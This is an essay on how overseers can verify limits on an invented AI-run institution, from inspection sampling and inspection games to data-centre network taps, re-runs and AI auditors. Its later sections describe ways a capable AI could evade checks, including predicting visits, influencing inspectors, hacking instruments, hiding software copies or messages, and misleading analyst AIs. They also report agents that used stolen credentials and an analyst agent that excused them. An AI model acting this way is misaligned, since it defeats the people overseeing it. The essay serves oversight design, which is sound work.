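Approval registries, hangar cameras and inspection teams all miss some breaches, and overseers don't have the resources to use every method everywhere each day. To decide how much checking is enough, they need to estimate the detection probability, which is the chance that a given programme of checks will find a breach if there is one. The calculation is short for visits to declared sites.

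### Visiting some of the sites

Suppose 2 of the institution's 40 sites are breaking a limit, and inspectors choose sites at random. The chance that their first visit is to a clean site is 38 in 40. If it is, 37 of the remaining 39 sites are clean, so the chance that the second is also clean is 37 in 39, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the inspectors find nothing. After ten visits it is 56 per cent, so they have only a 44 per cent chance of finding a violation. They need 31 visits to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

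The IAEA uses a quicker formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number in breach, β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing all d, and n is the number of items they must check. They miss any single bad item with probability 1 − n/N, so they miss all d with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. With 40 sites, 2 in breach and a β of 5 per cent, n comes to 31.06, which a cautious inspector would round up to 32, although the exact calculation gives 31. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the formula never adds more than three unnecessary checks in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

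Rare breaches take many visits to find this way. Finding a single bad site with 95 per cent confidence would take 38 visits, but if ten sites were bad, ten visits would be enough to find at least one.

Repeated visits help if the breach lasts. If inspectors visit 10 random sites every month, there is a 75 per cent chance each time that they don't visit a single bad site. The chance that they still haven't visited it is 42 per cent after three months and about 3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 12) after a year. They would visit each site three times a year on average. For comparison, the IAEA (2015) reported more than 2,700 inspections and design checks in 2014 across some 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about two each.

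Inspecting ten new sites a month would cover all 40 by the end of April, but the institution could keep its extra drones at sites the inspectors had already seen. Overseers could instead choose seven sites a month from those they have not seen recently and three from the whole list, so that a recently inspected site might be inspected again.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit the site. If they recognise it only half the time, their chance of finding it within the year falls from 97 to 80 per cent. The formula also assumes that the breach stays in one place, that the institution can't predict which sites inspectors will visit, and that the list of sites is complete.

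Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe how the agency combines the chance of picking a bad item with the chance of recognising it. They also assume that the cheat will choose the method that is hardest to detect. In one example, an imaginary plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kilograms of the isotope used in bombs, and inspectors measure 44 of them. If a thief takes the 75 kilograms he needs from just two cylinders, any instrument would show the loss, but the inspectors have only a 17 per cent chance of measuring at least one of them. If he takes 150 grams from every cylinder, every cylinder they measure will be short, but only their most precise instrument could show such a small loss. They use that instrument on seven cylinders, which gives them a more than 90 per cent chance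 of catching him.

The thief is therefore less likely to be caught if he takes a lot from a few cylinders, and less likely still if he steals from two kinds of stock. Bevill and colleagues calculate that if he nearly empties one enriched cylinder and takes the rest from the plant's depleted uranium, the chance of detection falls to 11.2 per cent. Inspectors who planned their checks separately for each kind of uranium would overestimate their chance of catching him.

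The institution could use the opposite method against limit B. It has declared 470 armed drones, so it needs 31 more to break the cap of 500, and it could put one extra drone at each of 31 sites. Inspectors who attribute a difference of one to miscounting would dismiss every extra drone they saw, so they should add up the differences across sites. Ten visits would find about eight sites with one drone too many and none with one too few, whereas honest miscounts would go in both directions.

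No amount of sampling from the institution's own list of sites helps with limit C, because a hidden site 41 would not be on the list. In 2014 the IAEA used the extra access allowed by the Additional Protocol only 78 times, partly to look for undeclared work.

Even for declared sites, a sample never shows that there are no breaches. Inspection guidance distributed by NAPPO, a North American plant protection body, makes the same point about pests in a shipment. Sampling can show only that the infestation is below some level, with a stated confidence. Ten clean visits wouldn't be very reassuring, because they would let the overseers say only, with about 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than ten of the 40 sites are in breach.

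### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20 of 100 institutions like the invented one are cheating. Overseers check all 100 with a programme that catches 80 per cent of breaches and never accuses an honest institution. They expose 16 of the cheats and miss four. Those four are among the 84 institutions with a clean result, so a clean result lowers the probability that any one institution is cheating from 20 per cent to just under 5 per cent.

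If the programme catches only 10 per cent of breaches, it exposes two of the 20 cheats and gives the other 98 institutions a clean result. Since 18 of those 98 are cheats, a clean result reduces the suspicion only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. An institution with something to hide would prefer this programme to one that catches more breaches. If the programme has no chance of finding the breach, as when inspectors look for site 41 by visiting the other 40, the suspicion stays at 20 per cent however many clean reports they write.

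The 20 per cent starting figure is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Someone who starts with a 60 per cent suspicion will still be at 23 per cent after a clean result from the better programme. The overseers can't settle that disagreement, but they can publish the detection probability with each result so that readers can calculate from their own starting point.

### False alarms

Cameras and sensors also give false alarms. If the instruments at each of the 40 sites give one on 1 per cent of days, the overseers will receive 40 × 365 × 0.01 = 146 false alarms a year, nearly three a week. If the institution also commits one real breach that year and it sets off an alarm, only one alarm in 147 is genuine. Staff who have already driven out to a hundred false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

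The overseers can make the alarm less sensitive. According to Bevill and colleagues, IAEA inspectors treat an item as defective only if its measured value differs from its declared value by more than three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the instrument's error). If errors follow a bell curve, a correctly declared item will measure that far below its declared value about once in 740 measurements, which would mean about 20 false alarms a year across the 40 sites. But a real shortfall exactly as large as the threshold would go undetected half the time.

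Another option is to act only when two separate instruments raise an alarm on the same day. If their errors are unrelated, that would cut the false alarms to between one and two a year. But if each instrument catches 80 per cent of breaches, both will catch the same breach only 64 per cent of the time.

Someone has to make this trade-off, preferably before there is a dispute. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers decided that the agency needed figures for how much material matters, how soon inspectors should discover its loss, how likely they should be to discover it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The founders of the invented institution could require a 90 per cent chance of visiting a single bad site within three months, with no more than 20 false alarms a year. That would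 take 22 random visits a month. Without such figures, someone could cut the programme to two visits a month and still claim that inspectors were checking the sites.

### Checks that fail together

As with the paired roadside sensors, a second method helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose satellite pictures and hangar-door cameras each catch 80 per cent of illegal drone movements. If their failures are unrelated, only 4 per cent of movements will escape both, and finding nothing with either method would lower an estimated 20 per cent chance of an illegal movement to about 1 per cent.

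But neither method can show what is inside a closed lorry. If every movement they miss is in a closed lorry, the two together still catch only 80 per cent, and the overseers have in effect paid twice for one method. An intermediate case is more likely. Suppose 10 per cent of the illegal drones travel in closed lorries, and each method independently misses one in nine of the rest. Together they catch 89 per cent, and more cameras could not raise this above 90. An inspector who opened lorries would be more useful. Before buying another instrument, the overseers should ask whether a trick that defeats their existing ones would defeat it too.

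### Why visits must be unpredictable

From the 1960s, mathematicians studied arms-control inspection as a game between an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may want to cheat. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, introduces the idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the chance of a check is greater than the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would need to check one trip in 20. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked.

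Avenhaus compares what a state gains by breaking a treaty undetected with what it loses if inspectors catch it. The state will comply if its chance of being caught is greater than gain ÷ (gain + loss). That chance must be above 75 per cent if the gain is three times the loss, but only above 25 per cent if the loss is three times the gain. Founders who can't pay for more inspections could therefore raise the penalty instead, but this works only if the institution believes that somebody will impose it.

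In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied what happens when the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version. Suppose the overseers can make one surprise visit to a site each quarter, and the institution would lose as much by being caught cheating as it would gain by succeeding. If the visit is equally likely to fall in any of the three months, the institution can wait for it and cheat afterwards, and two times out of three it will have at least one month left to do so. The best plan gives January and February a one-in-four chance each and March one in two. Waiting then works only half the time, and the institution gains no more on average by cheating at once.

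Any quota creates a free period of this kind. Under the INF Treaty, a side that had received its twentieth short-notice inspection of the year knew that no more could come until the next year. The overseers could avoid this by drawing lots every day, giving each site a 1-in-120 chance of a visit even if inspectors had been there the day before. They would still make about ten visits a month on average, but some days would need several teams and others none. A given site would have about a 95 per cent chance of being visited within a year, slightly lower than if the overseers visited ten different sites each month.

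The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better by announcing the odds of a visit and committing to them. Without a commitment, an inspector who expects good behaviour is tempted to save the visit for later. The institution knows this, so it sometimes cheats. If a roulette wheel with known odds decides when to visit, the inspector can't give in to the temptation. In von Stengel's version, the institution then complies until the visits run out, and cheats after that.

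The overseers should therefore publish the odds and keep the dates secret. They could also lodge a cryptographic commitment to each month's draw and open it when the month ends, which would show that they had not singled out or spared any site.

### Air quality on the days nobody measures

In the models, the inspected party calculates as carefully as a mathematician. American pollution rules provide some evidence of how people respond to a predictable schedule. Counties must keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit, but measuring them takes a lot of manual work. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the yearly cost of a site at about $41,000 with daily measurements and $21,000 with measurements every sixth day. It let many sites use the six-day schedule and published the dates before the year began.

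Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The study used a NASA satellite that passed over in the morning whether or not the monitor below was running. The satellite readings showed 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days. When a county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, the gap exceeded 7 per cent.

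Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent cause for the gap. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit, mostly on the six-day schedule. When the EPA's network retired a monitor, pollution there rose on the days it would have measured, closing the gap. It seems that someone had been holding pollution down on those days and stopped after the monitor was retired.

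Zou suspects that local governments played a part in this, since they face penalties when a county fails and they know the recent readings. On monitored days, cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less or save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, and it doesn't show that officials told factories when to cut back.

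The average gap of 1.6 per cent is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap was largest when a county was close to failing, which is when the regulator most needed an accurate figure.

At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and could have been chance, so more frequent checks probably help. Random dates would be hard to keep secret. Local staff must know the date to prepare and collect the filters, and Zou doubts that they would keep it from the polluters. Local staff may also be able to switch a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic.

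The overseers would have the same trouble keeping a visit secret. If the inspectorate books hotel rooms near site 12 on Monday, the institution may learn about Tuesday's inspection before the inspectors are told.

### North Korea's two buildings

A surprise visit achieves little if the inspectors are refused entry. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 30 January 1992. That spring it declared that it had separated plutonium, a material used in some nuclear bombs, only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

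Inspectors took samples to test this account. Plutonium from a reactor slowly produces another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations over a few years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from producing it. According to the IAEA, the results suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but they could not show whether it was a few grams or several kilograms.

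More waste would have helped to answer that question. American intelligence had found two sites that seemed to hold some, and North Korea had tried to camouflage them. The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea offered to go on discussing the inconsistencies but refused entry, as a report to the United Nations describes. It said the buildings were military.
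- On 25 February the agency's board backed the request.
- On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred it to the Security Council.
- On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained.

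Fifty-one days after Blix's request, the board found that North Korea had broken its agreement and, separately, that the agency could not verify that all the nuclear material was still in peaceful use. The board did not have to decide how much plutonium North Korea had hidden. Nobody disputed that Blix had asked to enter and that North Korea had refused. If the board had waited for proof of hidden plutonium, it would have needed evidence from the buildings that North Korea had closed.

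The finding did not get inspectors into the buildings. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In September its minister told Blix that the agency "must not unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only", according to a later report to the United Nations. China, which could veto sanctions, opposed them. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production and agreed to put off the question of its past nuclear activity. The freeze lasted until 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In September 2022 the IAEA reported that it had not had access to any site in the country since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

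The inspectors had therefore detected the problem within months, and the board had acted within weeks, but North Korea faced no penalty that it feared more than an inspection.

### When refusal is itself a breach

The IAEA's board judges each refusal on its facts, but sport has a stricter rule. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses a test without a compelling reason has committed a violation, even if the sample would have been clean. If the penalty for refusing were lighter than the penalty for failing, athletes who had taken drugs would refuse. To allow for mistakes, the code treats missed tests and failures to report whereabouts as a violation only when an athlete has three within a year.

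A fixed rule for handling refusals gives the institution no reward for blocking access and spares overseers an argument about the institution's motives. Judging case by case allows for innocent refusals. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept inspectors out partly because he feared they would help his enemies kill him.

A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent institutions rarely refuse. Suppose the overseers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a building is site 41, and that a guilty institution would refuse entry 60 per cent of the time. If an innocent one would refuse 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 60 per cent. If an innocent one would refuse 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the building holds the names of informers, a refusal raises it only to 27 per cent.

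The founders could therefore make refusal a breach in its own right, without treating it as proof of anything else:

*If inspectors who show a valid order are not inside within two hours, the institution has broken its duty to admit them. The only excuse is a danger to life that the inspectors can confirm for themselves, and it expires after 24 hours.*

An institution with real secrets could still protect them through managed access once the inspectors were inside. The penalty for refusing entry would have to match the penalty for the most serious breach the building could hide, since a guilty institution will otherwise refuse and take the lighter penalty. This rule would sometimes punish an honest commander who kept the gate shut during an attack. It would also let a hostile overseer create a breach by demanding entry when the institution had to refuse, so someone other than the inspector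 should sign the order for entry.

The institution could withdraw access a little at a time, as Iran did with the IAEA's cameras, so that no single step seemed worth starting a crisis over. To prevent this, the founders could list the access that inspectors must have and treat the loss of anything on the list for more than a week as a refusal.

### Who calls for an inspection

Since governments are reluctant to demand challenge inspections, the overseers might prefer the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. The proposal leaves open the hard question of how sensitive the triggers should be. At 146 false alarms a year, inspectors would make about three pointless visits a week. The institution could also set off alarms on purpose, to tire the inspectors out or to watch how they respond.

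Triggering an inspection only when two unrelated instruments both indicate a breach would avoid most of this, but it would miss more breaches. The overseers could also keep any member's right to ask for an inspection, for cases where the evidence is a witness or an intelligence report. Random visits help too, because when inspectors visit ten sites a month chosen by lot, a visit doesn't imply an accusation. Inspectors can also add a visit prompted by an informer without exposing the informer, provided the overseers don't have to publish the reason for each visit until much later.

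### Who decides, and on what proof

In the North Korean case, Blix and his staff reported the facts, the board decided that they amounted to non-compliance, and the Security Council was responsible for the response. The founders should keep these jobs separate, because an inspector who knows that a finding will start a crisis may soften it. But governments that depend on the institution for protection would be poor judges of whether it had broken a limit, so a panel of judges and engineers could decide that instead. Several governments and parliaments would each appoint some of the panel's members for a single fixed term, and the institution would have no say in choosing or dismissing them.

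The standard of proof should depend on what follows from the finding. As a rough rule, the overseers should act when the probability of a breach is greater than

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of failing to act)

Suppose that ignoring a real breach would do 20 units of harm and an unnecessary recount of the drones would do 1. The overseers would then need to be only about 5 per cent sure of a breach to justify a recount. If grounding the drones for a week without cause would also do 20 units, because people would go undefended, the overseers should be at least 50 per cent sure before grounding them. If closing the institution down by mistake would do 180 units, they should be 90 per cent sure. Nobody can measure these harms this precisely, but the calculation shows why a single standard would be a mistake. If the overseers had to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt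 before recounting the drones, they would hardly ever recount them.

The panel should be able to return three verdicts: the institution kept the limit, it broke the limit, or the overseers were unable to verify. Without the third, panel members who have seen no proof of a breach will feel pressure to announce that the institution kept the limit, even if the inspectors were never let in. The founders should also attach a consequence to the third verdict, or the institution will have little reason to avoid it. For limit B, they could ground all the drones at any site where inspectors have been unable to count them, until the count is done.

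Finally, the founders should decide what happens if the politicians disagree. Under the Security Council's rules, one permanent member can block sanctions. The founders could do the reverse and have the grounding take effect 48 hours after the panel's verdict unless two-thirds of the member governments vote to stop it. Governments that support the institution would then have to defend it in public, and the overseers would not need to find a majority willing to confront it. But the panel would sometimes be wrong, and two days leaves little time to gather the votes to overrule it.

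## What changes when the institution is run by AI more capable than its inspectors

People designed the checks described so far to catch other people. Human cheats forget details, quarrel and sometimes defect, and they are about as capable as their inspectors. If the institution's AI planned better than any human, the inspectors would lose that rough equality.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how large the gap between AI and its inspectors might become. Data-centre security specialists worry most about an attack on the scale of 1,000 people working for years with $1 billion, which few governments could mount today. Once AI systems match human experts, a single operation might use 100,000 of them. Research might also speed up so much that decades of progress took months, and inspectors can't replace cameras and chips that quickly. The paper concludes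 that it is probably futile to design methods now that would hold against AI far more capable than any human.

The paper also points out that inspectors can use AI. If two rival states have similar AI, the advantages might roughly cancel out. The overseers of the invented institution might not have that balance, because the AI they are watching could be the most capable in the world.

### What cleverness can and can't change

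Many of the overseers' checks don't require them to outthink the AI. A drone takes up space in a hangar no matter how capable its operator is. A new building needs deliveries and a power supply, and computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

Random visits also remain useful, because even the most capable institution has only a 1 in 40 chance of guessing which site the overseers will draw.

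But a very capable institution could still gain an advantage in at least four ways:

- It could predict visits from small clues. If travel arrangements narrow tomorrow's visit to four sites, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 2.5 to 25 per cent.
- It could influence the inspectors. An institution that knows their careers, debts and opinions might find an argument or an offer that works on each of them.
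- It could reach any instrument connected to a network, including instruments that their makers consider secure.
- It could act through others, such as contractors or friendly militias, so that no armed unit in the forbidden territory officially belonged to it.

Better procedures reduce the first three risks. Several teams can stand ready every morning, so travel arrangements reveal less. Inspectors can work in pairs, report counts instead of opinions, and avoid private conversations with the institution's AI. Some cameras can store pictures on an offline device that an inspector collects by hand, though the overseers then learn of a breach days later.

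The fourth risk is harder to reduce, because the breach would involve things the overseers don't count. The founders could extend limit A, the ban on armed units inside the territory, to anyone the institution pays, equips or directs. The overseers would then have to trace money and orders, which are much harder to see than lorries.

Physical checks therefore remain useful against a more capable institution, but they cover only physical limits. To check limits D and E, on lethal force and political surveillance, the overseers also need to know something about what the AI does, and its computers are the most promising place to look.

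### What outsiders can already see of the computers

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large data centres from satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements. Much of the work involves counting the cooling fans on the roof or beside the building and measuring their width, which indicates how much heat the cooling system can remove and so roughly how much power the computers use. If the system can remove 100 megawatts of heat, and each advanced AI chip with its supporting equipment uses about 1.2 kilowatts, the building could hold around 83,000 chips.

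These estimates are approximate and cover only sites that somebody has found. When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, it estimated that the listed sites held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Thermal images can help outsiders check whether equipment is running, as a dispute in Memphis in 2025 showed. Elon Musk's company xAI was powering a data centre there partly with gas turbines. It had applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35, and the mayor said that only 15 were running. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, published aerial thermal images in which 33 were hot. The campaigners needed no access to the site, and they could compare their count with the permit application. The images could not show what the computers were doing with the power.

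Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this kind of coarse detection as possible now and notes that infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI from weather simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such a method would raise false alarms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more sceptical about finding hidden sites. A cluster of 5,000 advanced chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Twenty such clusters working together would have 100,000 chips. Chips also do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year, so in three years a cluster with the same computing power might need only 1.5 megawatts. The disagreement is mostly about size,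 because satellites can find an enormous data centre in open country, but a small one in a city looks like many other buildings.

The paper therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. For limit C, the overseers could count chips as they count drones. If factories have delivered 60,000 chips to the institution and inspectors find 58,000 at its declared sites, the institution must account for the other 2,000.

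Even that count might miss a secret copy of the institution's software running on a few dozen chips. Such a copy could plan an operation and would be very hard to find from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That covers the training of the largest AI systems, but running a finished system takes far fewer chips.

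### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Inside a declared data centre, overseers can learn much more. Baker and colleagues split the task into three parts: showing that the declared work ran as described and followed the rules, that the known computers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden computers. They propose six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

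The most detailed designs start with network taps, devices that copy whatever passes along a cable. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states could use them. Applied to the invented institution, the process would go like this:

1. The overseers put a tap on every link between the data centre and the outside world. Each tap turns the passing traffic into short codes, the cryptographic commitments already described for approvals, and sends the overseers only the codes.
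2. The institution keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which job each part belongs to.
3. Later, the overseers pick some codes at random. The institution must bring the matching traffic into a sealed room at the data centre.
4. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the institution, one by the overseers and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the codes and runs the job again.
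5. Software examines whether the job was of a permitted kind.
6. If all the computers agree, the result leaves the room. It says as little as possible, such as which codes passed.

If the institution can't produce traffic that matches a code, it has failed the check. If a re-run gives a different answer, the institution may have lied about the job or something may have broken, so someone has to investigate. If the computers disagree with one another, no result leaves the room until someone finds out why.

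The institution will worry that a tap could leak its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a glass splitter on the cable to the overseers. The splitter gives the institution an exact copy of everything the overseers receive, so it can recalculate the codes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The two sides can then certify the data without trusting each other's chips. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

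The computers in the sealed room raise a similar problem, because chips fast enough to re-run AI work are too complicated to inspect fully. Cankaya suggests that each side pair a fast machine with a very simple one. The simple machine sends the fast one the job's inputs but not the institution's declared answer, then compares that answer with the fast machine's result. A corrupted fast machine therefore couldn't just repeat the declared answer.

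### How much a sample reveals

The overseers could repeat a random sample of the institution's jobs rather than all of them. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1 per cent of jobs are false, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false job. The sample size needed barely depends on the total number of jobs, so the method is practical for a very large data centre.

Sampling works less well for rare breaches. Suppose the institution runs a million jobs a month. If 1,000 of them break a limit, a sample of 3,000 will probably include at least one. If only ten do, the chance of including one is about 3 per cent. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a single unlawful order among a million lawful ones, so the overseers would need another reason to examine the hour when it was given, such as a witness or an unexplained crater.

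Running a job again may not give the same answer either. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI systems do billions of such sums, in an order that depends on the equipment and on how many requests they handle together. Cankaya proposes that the data centre record those conditions so that another computer can reproduce the rounding.

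*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) instead measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, and treats whatever remains unexplained as an upper limit on the hidden information that could have left. This tolerates small mismatches but doesn't rule out a small secret message. The paper also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which would verify the result mathematically and make the sealed room unnecessary. Such proofs are still slow. In a test that Cankaya cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single step of work by a medium-sized language model.

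Power sensors provide a separate check on the total. If the declared jobs should have used 8 megawatts and the meter shows 10, the overseers can ask about the other two. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to learn to predict a job's power use accurately enough for this, and to build sensors that are hard to tamper with.

### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
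| Satellite pictures, thermal images and power totals | Ansari: coarse detection is possible now |
| Inspectors counting chips in data centres | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: could start immediately if governments let them in |
| Network taps | Cankaya and colleagues: a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but nobody has tested the full design |
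| Power sensors and re-running of work | Baker and colleagues: a determined state could probably get round them until research advances |
| Meters built into chips | Ansari: up to four years to develop, then about four more to spread |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Baker and colleagues: need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain |

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to network taps. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would account for less than 0.01 per cent of the site's cost, although taps on the much busier cables inside it would have to be phased in.

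The estimates of timing differ partly because they describe different things. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months of an agreement, using equipment they can already buy. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-centre work are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. A working demonstration in one room by next year would be consistent with both views. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory board is more optimistic about simpler questions, such as how much computing power exists, where it is, and how much of it trains new systems.

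The researchers also disagree about what to build first. Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Cankaya would give up on chips that both sides trust and compare untrusted ones instead. Cankaya also argues that overseers need a record of each job, because it is hard to tell from totals whether anyone broke the rules. A commenter on the forum version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, replied that rough classification of what the chips are doing is urgently needed and should be the main early warning. According to Ansari, classifiers have correctly identified AI training 95 per cent of the time, but only in data centres whose operators weren't trying to fool them.

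The overseers could use both the rough signal and the samples, with the signal helping them choose which hours to examine more closely. But if the institution is more capable than they are, they should assume it can learn to make the signal look innocent, and keep drawing some of the samples at random.

### What a re-run can't explain

Suppose the institution recorded that its software examined a picture of a convoy and recommended a strike. The overseers can run the declared software on that picture and see whether it makes the same recommendation. If it does, they know that the recommendation came from the declared software and that nobody edited it afterwards. The OpenAI investigators could not have shown this just by comparing transcripts with a message board.

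Inspectors who re-ran the software would still not know why it recommended the strike. Its written reasoning would be the same on the second run, whether or not it was the true reason. If someone had trained the software to favour one side in a civil conflict, it would favour that side again in the re-run and pass the check. The picture might also be false, since the data centre received it from cameras that the institution controls.

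Overseers also can't use a re-run to detect work done elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover the search for hidden computers. Drones are a particular problem because they can carry their own AI chips. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as only very slightly verifiable today and partly verifiable after five years of effort, because governments are unlikely to let rivals examine their weapons closely. To check limit D, the overseers would therefore still need to compare strikes with the approvals in their own registry.

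### Who reads the data

Even a small sample could be too much for people to read, and an AI analyst can be a poor judge, as METR's team found when it used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials. An analysis agent suggested that a colleague had been too hard on the first agent, partly because that agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

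That analyst may simply have been careless. But if the institution supplied the analyst, the overseers would again be relying on its word, even if they held every record themselves. An analyst could be accurate about drone numbers for years and mislead the overseers only about the few records that mattered. The overseers have three main ways to protect themselves.

Inspectors can use simple instruments that don't require an analyst. A beam across a hangar door can count what passes, and a 20-line program can check whether each strike has an earlier approval code. A person can read the program in full in a few minutes. These tools don't become less reliable as the institution becomes more capable, provided it can't tamper with them, but inspectors can use them to answer only simple questions.

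For harder questions, the overseers can give the same records to two AI systems whose developers compete and answer to different governments. The overseers should show neither system the other's verdict or the institution's claims, for the same reason that Cankaya keeps the declared answer from the fast machine. People then read the cases where the systems disagree. This works badly if the systems share a weakness, which is likely if their developers trained them on much of the same text. An institution more capable than both systems might also mislead them.

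People can also check a random sample of the records the analysts have passed. If they read 300 and find no breach, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the passed records contain a breach that a person would recognise. In 10,000 records, that could still mean nearly 100 with breaches. Spot checks are therefore better for testing the analysts than for finding breaches. The overseers can test the analysts more directly by planting 50 invented breaches among the real records and counting how many the analysts report. If the analysts report 40, they probably catch about four in five, unless they can tell the planted records from the real ones.

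The overseers should probably use simple instruments where a limit allows, rival analysts for the rest, and people mainly to test the analysts and settle their disagreements. They should also keep the codes for old records indefinitely and require the institution to keep the records themselves. Cankaya points out that newer software can examine old evidence, so anyone who cheats today must also fool future analysts. A breach found five years late may be irreversible, but the prospect of discovery could still deter some breaches.

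### Checking limit E inside the data centre

The rewritten limit E fails when the institution already holds a party's messages and searches them without keeping a log, as in the Section 702 dispute. A network tap could help because it records all the traffic that crosses it, including a search result sent to an officer's screen, even if no one logged the search.

Cankaya describes software that could then judge what the work was for. In one recent design, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". For each sampled job, the overseers of limit E could ask such an auditor, "Did this job single out the messages of a registered political organisation?" They would learn the answer without reading the messages.

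The question needs careful wording, because software that scans all messages for bomb threats will also scan party members' messages. Answering it takes judgement, so the auditor will make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the month's million jobs break limit E and the overseers sample 10,000 jobs. The sample will contain about ten breaches. If the auditor catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent jobs, it will flag about eight breaches and 100 innocent jobs. A few cleared people could examine those roughly 108 jobs in the sealed room and find that the institution was watching political parties on a large scale.

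If the institution ran only ten such jobs, perhaps to follow one party leader, the sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The overseers could improve their chances by searching all the stored traffic for the leader's name, but party members would reasonably fear overseers searching for a politician's messages. An independent judge could approve each search, and the party could ask for one.

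This would still cover only the declared data centres. The taps would not record an officer reading the leader's messages on a borrowed laptop, so the overseers would have to rely on someone reporting it. Limit E would become easier to check, but it would still depend more than the other limits on insiders being willing to talk.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

AI companies have begun to let outsiders work among their staff, which is the closest existing arrangement to having overseers inside an AI-run institution. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they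 assess.

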